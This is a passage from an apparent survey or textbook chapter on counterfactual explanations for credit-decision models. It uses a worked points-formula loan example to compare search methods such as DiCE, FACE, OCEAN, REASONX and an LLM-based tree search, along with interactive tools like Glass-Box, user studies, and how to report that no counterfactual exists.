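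The real applicant in the table is nearer than the case with an income of £60,000 under the first set of spreads, and may be a more convincing example because that person did get the loan. But the applicant scores 2.5 points more than necessary, and a reader could easily conclude that all three differences mattered. In fact, if the income goes back to £40,000 and the debt to £20,000, the score is exactly 10.

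Researchers therefore judge counterfactuals on more than closeness. Validity means that the model gives the other outcome, which is true of all four rows. Sparsity means that few features change, which favours the first three rows. Plausibility means that the altered case resembles real cases, and the past applicant does best on this. Actionability means that the user could bring the change about, which for this applicant depends on facts that aren't in the model, such as whether they can wait a year.

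### Several different answers at once

A single counterfactual may name the one change the user can't make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, describe DiCE, a program that searches for several counterfactuals together. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity term is subtracted, so a more varied set lowers the total. Mothilal and colleagues tried a range of values and set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1.

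DiCE was designed for models that output a probability, usually with approval above 0.5. If the target is 1, Wachter's squared penalty keeps favoring further changes long after the model would approve, so the user is told to change more than necessary. DiCE instead uses a hinge penalty, which drops to zero once the candidate's probability passes the threshold by a set margin.

Diversity starts from how similar the counterfactuals are to one another. The similarity of any two is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. DiCE arranges all the similarities in a grid and computes the grid's determinant, a single number that gets close to zero when any two entries are near-duplicates. For two counterfactuals it is 1 minus the square of their similarity. "2 years in the job" and "2.1 years in the job" lie 0.05 apart, which gives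 a diversity of 0.09. "2 years in the job" and "a debt of £6,667" lie 1.83 apart, which gives 0.88. DiCE would therefore tend to return the second pair. (It averages the scaled changes where Wachter's formula adds them, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

DiCE makes each counterfactual sparser after generating it, by restoring small numerical changes to their original values, one at a time, as long as the new outcome holds. The same kind of trimming would leave the change in job as the past applicant's only difference.

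DiCE searches for valid counterfactuals but may not find them, because it improves random starting points over at most 5,000 steps. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid on the four data sets that Mothilal and colleagues tried. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) also reports 100% validity on German credit records and on data from the lender LendingClub, but as low as 68% on hospital triage data. Software that uses DiCE should run the model on every suggestion and discard any that don't change the outcome.

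Because DiCE also seeks variety, its counterfactuals are farther from the original case than those of methods that seek only closeness, and some are odd. In one example, a model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high school education would earn no more than $50,000. One of DiCE's four alternatives kept her job but gave her a master's degree and made her 65, married and male. Nobody could act on that alternative, although it does show a good deal about the model.

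To estimate whether sets of counterfactuals help people understand a model, Mothilal and colleagues had a simple program guess the model's decisions on other cases. The program used only the original case and its counterfactuals, and gave each new case the outcome of the nearest one. It did about as well as LIME, a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour around one case. They present this as a stand-in for tests with people, but it probably overestimates how well people would do, because the program compares every case exactly.

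### Staying close to real cases

A nearby case can be one that hardly ever occurs. In an extreme example from image recognition, changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier give a picture a completely different label. The altered picture is a counterfactual in the formal sense, as Wachter and colleagues point out, but a camera would not have produced it.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that counterfactual advice can harm applicants when it points to a region with few training cases, where models tend to be less reliable. An applicant who follows it may get the loan and then default. They also object that a counterfactual can describe a common kind of applicant but be hard for a particular person to reach. For example, a lender may tell a low-skilled applicant to double their salary, which is hard to do without first gaining skills.

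The simplest way to avoid unrealistic counterfactuals is to return a real case. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes a method that picks the nearest existing example from the other class. If a lender has approved few people like the applicant, the nearest approved case may be too different to be useful. The lender also has to make sure that nobody can recognise the past customer.

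FACE, which stands for "feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations", returns a real case too, but adds a route to it:

1. The program treats each past case as a point and links any two that are close together.
2. It removes links that stand for impossible changes, such as getting younger.
3. It gives each remaining link a length, which is greater where there are few cases.
4. It finds the shortest route from the user's case to one that the model approves with enough confidence and that has enough similar cases around it.

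For the loan applicant, the route might pass through someone with £42,000, £18,000 and a year and a half in the job, who scores 9, and end at the past applicant with 12.5. Every stage is a real past case, but each belongs to a different person, so the route doesn't show that anyone went through them in order. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial data set and on handwritten digits, where it gradually turned a zero into an eight, so their tests provide no evidence about loan applicants. FACE can also return no result if its settings are strict.

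*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on the same idea with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how features vary together. A program can use the network to estimate how unusual the cases along a route are, then multiply that estimate by the route's length. Because the network supplies these estimates, the route doesn't have to go from one recorded person to the next.

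Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, still construct the counterfactual but steer it towards typical cases. They add a term to the objective that grows with the squared distance between the candidate and a prototype, which can be a real case from the other class that lies near the user's. Their example is a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms may raise the prediction above that figure, but houses worth more than £500,000 usually have more floor space too, so the altered house looks like a cheap one with too many bedrooms. The prototype term also increases the floor space, which makes the counterfactual more typical but less sparse. The term encourages plausible counterfactuals but doesn't guarantee them.

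A newer approach uses diffusion models, which are behind many image generators and learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) applies them to tables like those lenders keep. The program adds noise to the user's record, then removes it in steps. At each step it nudges the record towards the wanted outcome and, for numerical features, towards the original values. Categories such as a loan's term are harder to nudge because they have no values in between, so the program represents them as blends of categories and picks one at the end.

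On four data sets, two of them about lending, 94% to 99% of the diffusion model's counterfactuals were valid, compared with 57% to 73% for Wachter's method. Wachter's method produced the closest counterfactuals on all four. On the LendingClub data, their average distance was 0.34, compared with 0.59 for the diffusion model. Wachter's method may have had low validity because it aims for the boundary and can stop just short of it. The settings may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues ran the older methods with a software library's defaults. FACE was valid only 75% to 86% of the time in their tests, which is strange because it should return only cases the model has already classified as wanted.

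### Methods that prove their answer

Some methods can prove that no nearer case has a different outcome, but they need a full description of the model, so the operator must be willing to share it with the software.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that could change the decision if their values changed and everything else stayed the same. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. The definition doesn't use distance. The loan applicant has three such explanations, each with one feature: income, debt and time in the job. These explanations don't include amounts, so the applicant learns that a different income alone could have changed the result, but not that it would take £60,000.

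They also define a "why" explanation, a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Their main theorem is that every "why" explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Each of the applicant's three contrastive explanations is a different single feature, so the "why" explanation has to include all three.

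Suppose a person with an income of £20,000, a debt of £10,000 and one year in the job scores 5. Clearing the debt would raise the score only to 8, so debt alone can't change the decision, but income alone or time in the job alone could. The "why" explanation is therefore income and time in the job together. As long as those two stay the same, the lender will refuse this person whatever they owe. This is useful to someone about to spend their savings on paying off a loan.

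The guarantee depends on which values the program allows. If it allowed no income above £50,000, income would no longer be an explanation for the first applicant, because changing it could raise the score only to 8. The basic definition also accepts any different outcome. If the lender also offered a smaller loan, a set of features might qualify as an explanation even if changing them could get the applicant only that smaller loan.

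Decision trees, which Glass-Box searched, are easier to search because each route through the tree is a list of conditions. *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) presents REASONX, which turns each route into a set of inequalities, combines them with any further limits, and solves for the nearest point that leads to the wanted outcome. REASONX can also explain other kinds of model through a tree trained to imitate them. The nearest point is then exact for the tree, but the original model may still not give it the wanted outcome.

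Lenders often use tree ensembles, which combine the votes of a hundred or more decision trees. Each tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so if no tree has an income threshold between £45,000 and £60,000, the model treats incomes of £46,000 and £59,000 the same. A program searching for the nearest case with a different outcome therefore only has to consider a finite number of ranges for each feature, although the number of combinations is huge.

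Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wrote the problem as equations and inequalities and gave it to a general-purpose solver, which rules out whole groups of combinations at once. Their program, OCEAN, found the nearest counterfactual in a few seconds on each of eight data sets. Feature tweaking, an earlier shortcut that tries out alternative paths in each tree, found no counterfactual on two of the data sets, although some existed. Where it did find them, they were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the nearest ones. The figure for German credit records was 4.8, so a loan applicant could be told to pay off several times as much debt as necessary.

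*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of exact solver on ten data sets. The paper's own program, CPCF, was the best overall and proved its answer optimal in almost every case. For ensembles of 100 trees whose votes carry different weights, it typically took between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set. A different solver was faster on ensembles in which each tree casts one whole vote. If time runs out, CPCF and OCEAN can return the best counterfactual found so far, with a limit on how much nearer any other could be.

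These proofs assume a given distance measure. In the loan example, "2 years in the job" and "pay your debt down to about £6,667" can each be proved nearest, but under different sets of spreads.

### Search by a language model with a fixed budget

In the systems described so far, a language model at most calls the search software. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026), the language model proposes the changes itself. Each call to the model takes time and costs money, so the program, ReCo-MCTS, tries to find as many different valid counterfactuals as it can within 30 calls per applicant.

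Each call gives the language model a partly changed application and a record of recent attempts, and asks for five proposals that each change up to three features. Ordinary code rejects proposals that break the rules, such as those that alter a fixed feature, and runs the decision model on the rest. Every proposal that passes the rules becomes a branch that later calls can extend, even if the decision model refused it. The program chooses the next branch with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. A branch does well if approval is likely and its changes are small, few and unlike those already found.

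Tabei tried this on 400 cases from four data sets. ReCo-MCTS found an average of 75.2 distinct counterfactuals per case and DiCE found 21.0, and both found at least one for almost every case. Every counterfactual ReCo-MCTS returns is valid, because it keeps only those the decision model approved. Its counterfactuals were also closer to real cases than DiCE's, but they changed 4.2 features on average, while DiCE's averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.3 across the data sets. ReCo-MCTS took 232 seconds per case and DiCE took about one second.

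ReCo-MCTS ran the decision model about 127 times per case, and DiCE ran it 10,000 times. When limited to 1,000 runs, DiCE returned nothing. The language model is therefore most attractive when each run of the decision model is slow or expensive. It is also attractive when the operator can't share its past cases, because ReCo-MCTS needs only the features' permitted values and typical spreads. However, ReCo-MCTS doesn't guarantee that any of its counterfactuals is the nearest.

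A list of 75 suggestions is of little use to a refused applicant, so a lender would have to pick two or three. When Tabei allowed only one change per proposal, the number of suggestions fell to 52.5 and the average number of changed features fell to 2.8. That setting is probably better for this purpose.

### Choosing counterfactuals for lay users

Validity should come first, because an invalid counterfactual tells the user that a change would alter the decision when it would not. The nearest valid case is usually right at the threshold, so rounding can easily make it invalid. The debt of "about £6,667" in the table is really £6,666.67. Rounded to £6,667, it gives a score of 9.9999, and the lender refuses. Rounded down to £6,600, it gives 10.02. The program should therefore run the model on the rounded figures that the user will see.

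Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can put them farther from the original case, depending on the data. Parmentier and Vidal measured plausibility with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that split the data until each case stands alone. Unusual cases separate from the rest after few splits, so the program can exclude any counterfactual that separates too early. On German credit records, only a quarter of the nearest counterfactuals passed this test, and requiring all of them to pass raised the average distance about twelvefold, from 0.09 to 1.13. On news articles and spam emails, every counterfactual already passed, so the distance stayed the same.

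Khouna and colleagues ran a similar test on German credit records and found that about 70% of the nearest counterfactuals passed. The share evidently depends a lot on the details, and Parmentier and Vidal had used only 20 cases per data set. Both teams found that the requirement slowed the search. CPCF went from 3.4 seconds to 12.2 on the credit records, which is a long wait in a chat. A lender can avoid the wait by running the search when it makes the decision, before the applicant asks anything.

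Parmentier and Vidal argue that closeness and plausibility don't compete, because a misleading target helps nobody, however near it is. This is a good argument for someone who plans to act on the answer, but a weaker one for someone who wants to check the lender's records. Wachter and colleagues note that an error in one entry need not bring errors in the others, so the case to look for is the same application with one figure corrected, whether or not such applications are common.

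To keep its suggestions actionable, the program can hold fixed the features nobody can change, let age only rise, and link features that move together. Parmentier and Vidal also allow a separate weight for each feature and direction of change, so a lender could count £10,000 of extra income as harder than £10,000 of repaid debt. But somebody has to choose those weights, and they will not suit everyone. An applicant who is about to retire, for example, can't spend another year in the job, whatever weight that change is given.

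Limiting which features the search may change can also hide what an applicant most needs to know. If the program holds race fixed, it will never return "you would have got the loan if you were white", even when that is true. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes race proves that the decision depended on it, but that leaving race unchanged doesn't show whether it did. The lender should also run an unrestricted search, at least for its own checks, and should not present the restricted answer as a full account of the refusal.

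For most refused applicants, the best reply is probably two or three valid counterfactuals that each change one or two features and differ from one another, with implausible ones removed beforehand. Only tests with users can show whether people learn more from the closest case or from a typical one. A lender with a points formula like this one doesn't need any of the software above, because it can find all three single-feature changes by dividing the 4 missing points by the number that multiplies each feature.

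## Follow-up questions and limits set by the user

The nearest counterfactual for the loan applicant is a second year in the job, which is no help to someone whose contract ends next month. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura (2025) point out in *UGCE* that people often realise a change is unrealistic only after someone suggests it. It is therefore easier to suggest a change, let the applicant reject part of it, and search again than to ask all applicants in advance what they can and can't change.

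### Glass-Box and its ten applicants

Glass-Box, the voice prototype mentioned earlier, works this way. Sokol and Flach (2018) built the small device from a Google voice-assistant kit. It explains the decisions of a decision tree they trained on the German credit records.

A visitor plays one of ten fictional loan applicants. Each applicant has a printed card with their details and a QR code that the device scans. The visitor can correct the details ("I am 27 years old, not 45"), hear the decision, and then challenge it aloud or by typing on a web page that also shows a transcript.

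Online services convert the speech to text, and a language component works out the request. Simple logic then turns the request into limits on which features the counterfactual may or must change. The search runs within those limits, and the program puts the result into a sentence. Sokol and Flach also had to annotate the data by hand so that the replies would read naturally, and anyone using Glass-Box with other data would have to do this again. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) advise researchers who only want to study explanations to avoid this work by having a hidden person stand in for the language software.

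### Comparing the leaves of a tree

Suppose the lender replaced its points formula with a small decision tree. The tree approves anyone with at least two years in the job. It approves the rest if their debt is £6,600 or less or, failing that, if their income is £60,000 or more. It refuses everybody else. Three of the tree's four end points, known as leaves, mean approval. The applicant failed all three tests and is at the fourth.

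Glass-Box treats each test as a true-or-false condition and describes every leaf by the conditions on the path to it. It compares the applicant's leaf with each leaf that has the other outcome and starts with the one that differs in the fewest conditions. A condition that appears on only one of the two paths does not count as a difference. The income leaf, which is next to the applicant's in the tree, is one change away. The leaf for two years in the job is on the far side of the tree, but it is also one change away because its path has no conditions on debt or income.

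This count ignores the size of a change, so raising an income by half counts the same as raising it by £1. It can also miss a condition that isn't on the applicant's present path. For example, if the tree refused people with two years in the job who had missed payments, the count wouldn't include missed payments as a difference, even if the applicant had missed several. Running the tree on the altered application before replying would catch the error.

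### Four kinds of question

Glass-Box accepts three forms of "why" question, as well as what-if questions. The table applies them to the original points formula. The three single changes are equally short, so the choice between them in the table is based on the distance measure from the previous section, with a typical spread of two years for time in the job.

| Question | Limit on the search | Answer for the applicant |
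|---|---|---|
| Why? | None | 2 years in the job |
| Why, despite my short time in the job? | Time in the job must stay at 1 year | A debt of £6,600 |
| Why, given my income? | Income must be among the changes | An income of £60,000 |
| What if my debt were £10,000? | No search, because the user supplies the change | 9 points, still refused |

In Sokol and Flach's sample conversation, an applicant who earns £750 learns that earning more than £1,000 would have been enough. The applicant then asks what to do "disregarding my income and employment type", and Glass-Box suggests paying back two existing loans. Users can also ask "why" given one feature and despite another in the same question.

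The words "given" and "despite" are risky labels for these limits. In everyday English, "Given my income, what can I do?" means that the income will stay the same, which is the opposite of its meaning in Glass-Box. The system's builders also used "(partially-)fixed" in 2018 for a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged, but in 2020 for one that has to change it. A lender would do better to use the labels "I can't change this" and "Tell me about this one".

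The limit "income must change" also needs care when the model isn't a decision tree. With the points formula, a program that applies the limit literally could return two years in the job and an income of £40,001. This answer changes both features and is nearer to the original case than an income of £60,000, but the extra pound doesn't affect the outcome. The program should require the change in income to be necessary for the new outcome. A tree avoids the problem because a change counts only if it crosses one of the tree's thresholds.

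A what-if question can start from the applicant's real case or from a counterfactual that Glass-Box has just suggested. Suppose Glass-Box tells the applicant that a debt of £6,600 would have been enough, and the applicant asks, "What if I earned £45,000?" The lender refuses with a score of 7 if the question starts from the real case, but approves with a score of about 11 if it starts from the suggested one. The reply therefore has to include the debt it is based on. Starting from the suggestion also helps the applicant check how close it is to a refusal. With a debt of £6,600 and an income only £1,000 lower, the score is 9.82 and the lender refuses.

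If the user keeps asking "Why?", Glass-Box gives longer and longer counterfactuals and tells the user when none are left. A tree has a limited number of leaves, so the list always ends. The points formula allows endless combinations of values, so the lender would have to decide where to stop. One option is to give a single counterfactual for each combination of features, which makes seven for a model with three features.

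Users can also ask Glass-Box, "Is the decision fair?" It then looks for a counterfactual that changes a feature its builders marked as protected, such as gender, and reports unfair treatment if it finds one. This gives users access to an unrestricted search that a lender might otherwise run only for its own checks. But the answer depends on which features the builders marked, so the check would miss an unmarked feature that acts as a proxy for a protected one.

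### What visitors thought of Glass-Box

Sokol and Flach collected opinions from 6 experts at an AI conference in 2018 and 11 visitors to a public research festival. The researchers report that most enjoyed asking questions by voice and that many were satisfied with the answers. Those who were satisfied said that the personalised explanations told them what they wanted to know, unlike the first, default explanation. Some found the synthetic voice "slow", "unnatural" and "clunky", and a few of them turned it off and read the replies.

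Participants' most common worry was that they could not argue with Glass-Box or convince it that a decision was wrong or had missed something about their case. A user can correct the input and restrict the search, but neither changes the rule behind the decision. Only a person with the authority to overrule the model can act on "You should count my freelance work", so the lender needs to offer a way to reach one. Some participants were also sceptical of the reply "I cannot help you with this query", which Glass-Box gave when it could not answer. From that reply, a user can't tell whether the program misunderstood the question or understood it and had no answer.

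This evidence is weak. Sokol and Flach approached only people who had already shown interest in the device and were willing to talk about it. The conversations were unstructured, and the paper doesn't give the number of people who held each opinion. The participants asked about fictional applicants, so they had nothing at stake. They described what they liked, but their understanding of the model wasn't tested. The 2018 paper announced a study comparing the counterfactuals with the tree itself, but the 2020 paper reports only the informal feedback and leaves formal studies for later.

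Sokol and Flach also noticed two problems themselves. Some replies turned into a long "monologue", mostly because Glass-Box repeated the user's conditions back to them. The repetition helps users catch misunderstandings but is tiresome to listen to, and a screen could list the conditions next to the answer instead. People also tended to apply one applicant's explanation to similar applicants. For example, the loan applicant might tell a colleague that two years in the job is enough, but if the colleague has the same income and owes £30,000, two years would bring a score of only 7.

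### Adding and removing limits

Glass-Box's limits specify only which features may or must change. REASONX, the program that searches a decision tree by solving inequalities, also accepts limits on amounts. *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lists limits that fix a feature, let it move in only one direction, keep it within a range or make it depend on another feature.

REASONX can also return a range of solutions. It can handle the loan formula, which amounts to a tree with a single test. If the applicant can't wait another year, the remaining solutions are all the combinations of income and debt in which twice the income minus three times the debt is at least 6, in units of £10,000. An income of £45,000 with a debt of £10,000 satisfies this. That combination may suit someone who can manage a small rise in income and pay off half the debt, but a list of single changes would not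 include it. If the applicant adds that they can't repay more than £10,000, REASONX would leave only incomes of £45,000 or more.

The upper end of a range can matter too. In an earlier demonstration, State and colleagues used census records and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as approval for credit. For a 19-year-old man, REASONX first found two ways to change the result. After they fixed his age, only one remained, a capital gain above $5,119 and up to $5,316.50. A person who was told only "more than $5,119" and then had a gain of $6,000 would be outside that range.

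Limits in REASONX accumulate until the user retracts them. Users don't have to repeat, for example, that they can't wait a year, but they forget what they have ruled out. If an applicant excludes changes to time in the job and then to debt, REASONX will suggest only changes to income. If they exclude those too, it returns "No answer". The lender's page should list the current limits, each with a button to remove it.

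State and colleagues illustrate the intended use of REASONX with an invented dialogue. An applicant who needs at least €10,000 is told they would be accepted if they paid off a car lease or were ten years older. They find the second option strange and ask about applicants like them aged 35 or under. They learn that the model always refuses such people, and suspect age bias. REASONX can do these computations, but users have to write Python code rather than ask questions in conversation. The 2026 paper still lists a natural-language layer and user studies as future work.

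State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE on the census data, keeping race and sex fixed. The nearest counterfactuals from REASONX were on average 0.04 to 0.07 away from the original case, and those from DiCE were 0.41 to 0.73 away, depending on the settings and the distance measure. REASONX found a counterfactual for 96% of cases and DiCE for all. However, REASONX searched a decision tree trained to imitate the original model, and the tree agreed with the model 92% to 95% of the time, so some of REASONX's counterfactuals may not change the original model's decision.

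Each new limit makes REASONX start its search again. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura's UGCE avoids this by keeping a pool of candidate counterfactuals and repairing those that break the new limit. If the loan applicant ruled out a longer time in the job, UGCE would reset that feature to one year in every candidate and continue the search. In tests on five data sets, including the German credit records, this was consistently faster than starting again. The tests simulated changing limits and involved no users. For a model as small as the lender's, a fresh search is already fast enough.

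Systems that rely on a language model need a way to apply these limits. The counterfactual function that *SimXAI* specifies has no input for features that must stay unchanged. If the applicant says they can't wait a year, the language model could request several suggestions and drop the unsuitable ones, but it might end up with none even though a suitable one exists. Adding the limits to the function's inputs would solve this.

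### Negotiating what the system takes for granted

Some limits come from assumptions the system's designers made, and users may never hear about them. In *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals*, Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues (2022) propose letting users question these assumptions. An enthymeme is an argument with an unspoken premise. For example, "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter" works only if both people want to arrive quickly, and on a sunny day one of them might object. Berman and colleagues argue that counterfactual advice also relies on unspoken rules of thumb, such as that people can't become younger.

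In an invented loan conversation, the system first suggests an income above €2,500 and a more qualified job. The customer replies that a better job would be hard to get, so the system suggests an income above €3,000 in the present type of job. When the customer says this is out of reach too, the system has no other suggestions. It reveals the assumption it has been making and says it would have approved someone five years younger. The customer finds this useful because a partner might be eligible.

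The loan applicant asks no questions after the first "Why?", and the system has to treat each remark as a limit, even when the exact limit is unclear. If the applicant says they can't earn £60,000, they may mean that they can't earn any more than they do now, in which case their debt has to fall to about £6,600. But if they could earn £50,000, a debt of £13,300 would be low enough. The system could settle this by asking, "Could you earn a little more?"

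If the hidden assumption is revealed only as a last resort, a customer who accepts the first suggestion never learns that age counted against them. Someone who suspects discrimination shouldn't have to reject every other option to find out, and Glass-Box's fairness question is better in this respect. Berman and colleagues present their method as a sketch and had not yet built or tested it.

### How much control helps

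In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) in Karlsruhe tested whether people understand a model better when they control the search for counterfactuals. They gave 64 students half an hour with counterfactuals from a version of DiCE to work out which of five features affected a yes-or-no outcome. The features were labelled A to E, which kept students from relying on what they already knew about loans or health. About half of the students studied computer science, but few knew much about explanation methods.

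Kölmel and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of three versions. In the first, the search settings never changed. In the second, the program changed them at random before each search. In the third, students had a slider for each feature that could make changes to it more or less likely, or prevent them. In all three, students could choose among the same ten cases and request as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. Many earlier studies had instead compared an interactive interface with a static one that showed less, so any benefit might have come from the extra information.

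| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Satisfaction with explanations, 1 to 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| "I understand how the algorithm works", 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |

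Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did no better on the test. The small differences in test scores and satisfaction could easily be due to chance. Students with sliders were clearly more frustrated than both other groups, and they felt they understood the algorithm less well than students with fixed settings. Contrary to what Kölmel and colleagues expected, the random version did not produce the best understanding. Students with sliders also excluded features in a third of the available settings, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

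The study had about 21 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The test may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the groups, since all three averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10. The sliders may have caused some of the frustration. In the paper's description of the interface, lower slider values make a feature more likely to change, except for the lowest, which prevents it from changing. Another passage implies that the scale ran the other way.

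The students also had no reason to care whether feature B could change, whereas a loan applicant who rules out another year in the job wants advice they can use. The experiment did not test whether limits help with that, but it is evidence against giving applicants a panel of settings in the hope that they will learn how the model works. Kölmel and colleagues recommend sensible defaults and guided controls, and suggest that a dialogue might be less of a burden than sliders. The lender could follow this advice by running the search with its own settings first and putting an "I can't change this" button next to each suggested change.

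## What to say when no counterfactual is found

Each limit an applicant sets rules out some changes, and together the limits may rule out every change that would lead to approval. Suppose the loan applicant can't earn more than £44,000, can't get the debt below £10,000 and can't spend any longer in the job before reapplying. The best application within those limits, with an income of £44,000 and a debt of £10,000, scores 8.8 − 3 + 4 = 9.8. The lender requires 10, so no change within the applicant's limits would get them the loan.

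A search program returns nothing both when no counterfactual exists and when it stops too early. An applicant who sees only "no result" can't tell whether to ask again, reconsider a limit or try another lender. The interface therefore has to determine why the result is empty before it replies.

### Six causes of an empty result

The program may not have understood the question, in which case it never ran a search and its reply shouldn't imply that it did. Sokol and Flach's Glass-Box gave a fixed apology, which left users unsure whether it had misunderstood the question or had searched and found nothing.

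If the search did run, it may have run out of time, as any search with a fixed budget can, including the language-model search that Tabei limited to 30 calls. It may also have finished and found nothing within the user's limits. The lender's own restrictions can also be responsible. Suppose the formula took off 1 point for applicants under 30. A 28-year-old with an income of £45,000, a debt of £10,000 and a year in the job would score 9, and a 40-year-old with the same figures would score 10. If the lender holds age fixed, the program can't return the difference in age that lowered the first score. The lender may also exclude implausible cases when only implausible ones would succeed. Or the program may already have given every answer it had.

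*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines two of these causes, infeasibility and implausibility, separately. A counterfactual is feasible if it respects what the person can change and how features affect one another, even if it is implausible. Software that combines the two into one test can't show an applicant whether a change is impossible or only unusual.

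To find the cause, the program can repeat the search with one group of restrictions removed at a time. If a counterfactual appears when the user's limits are removed, those limits were the obstacle, and if one appears only when age can change, the cause is age. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, used a similar method on a model that predicted who would default on a credit card payment. By comparing searches with a feature locked and unlocked, they traced the cases with no counterfactual to a feature recording whether the person had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can undo. They suggested replacing it with a feature for recent defaults, which can change over time.

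### "We found none" and "there is none"

Suppose the applicant raises the income cap to £45,000. Only an application with an income of £45,000 and a debt of £10,000 now succeeds. In whole pounds, there are about 50 million combinations of an income from £40,000 to £45,000 and a debt from £10,000 to £20,000. A program that tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the right one, so it will almost certainly return nothing. It would also return nothing with the cap at £44,000, where no application succeeds. When a random search returns nothing, the lender can therefore truthfully say only "we found none".

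Telling an applicant that no counterfactual exists requires a proof. For the points formula, the proof is a single sum. Income adds at most 8.8, debt subtracts at least 3, and the job adds exactly 4, so the total can't exceed 9.8. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this argument called Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear limits has no solution, you can always multiply the limits by suitable numbers and add them up to reach a contradiction. For this applicant, those numbers are the formula's weights, 2, 3 and 4. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the program that found it.

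Ustun and colleagues get their proofs from integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some quantities can take only whole values. Their program lists the permitted values of each feature, so it never suggests an impossible value, such as half a credit card. A standard solver either returns the easiest change that gets approval or proves that there isn't one, in under a tenth of a second in their tests. The method works for models that add up weighted features, like the lender's. They note that a linear approximation of a more complicated model might still turn up a change, but couldn't prove that none exists.

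*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works for any model. It lists every version of the person's case that the limits allow, called the reachable set, and runs the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, a counterfactual exists within those limits, and if it refuses them all, none does. If the method has listed only part of the set and the model refuses all of that part, the method abstains, which is the formal equivalent of "we found none".

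If the loan applicant's income and debt change in steps of £1,000, the reachable set combines five incomes with eleven debts. The lender refuses all 55 of these applications. Raising the income cap to £45,000 expands the set to 66 applications, and the lender approves one. The set grows quickly as features are added, so Kothari and colleagues build it separately for groups of features that can change independently. The method can prove that no reachable change leads to approval, but only when each feature has a limited number of values. If income were measured to the penny, the lender would have to check a sample, which supports a statement about probability but not a proof.

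A proof that no counterfactual exists holds only for the feature limits it assumes. Ustun and colleagues show that if features have no upper or lower limits, a linear model with even one changeable feature always leaves a way to approval, though it might require an absurd income. They recommend generous limits, so that the program doesn't report that approval is impossible only because a limit was set too tightly. For the same reason, a reply that no change would be enough should include the limits it assumes.

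### How often no change is available

Kothari and colleagues measured this on three public credit datasets with three types of model. They imposed only limits that apply to everyone, such as that a person gets older as their account history gets longer. The table gives the percentage of refused people who had no available change.

| Data | Logistic regression (adds up weighted features) | XGBoost (tree ensemble) | Random forest (tree ensemble) |
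|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, 5,842 people | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit records, 1,000 people | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The choice of model matters, although no type was best throughout. On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could choose XGBoost and leave fewer people without an option, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the limits on allowed changes are too simple, people can appear to have options when they don't. When Kothari and colleagues required only that certain features not decrease and that others take whole values, about 99% of the people refused by logistic regression on the home-equity data seemed to have an available change.

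Searches fail much more often when they respect personal limits on what someone can change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated such limits on data modelled on the German credit records, where people could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An exhaustive search that accepted only plausible cases found a successful change for 95.9% of people when all four features could change, 79.6% with three, 53.9% with two and 22.0% with one. They chose the changeable features at random, so real applicants' limits may be more or less restrictive. Still, designers who put an "I can't change this" button beside each suggestion should expect many searches to fail.

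The lender's standard for plausibility also affects the count. Budde and colleagues' other method preferred plausible changes but did not require them. With one changeable feature, it found a valid change for 83.6% of people, but only 25.8% of people got one that was at least as typical of the data as their real case. Some applicants would therefore get no suggestion from the method that requires plausibility and an odd one from the method that doesn't.

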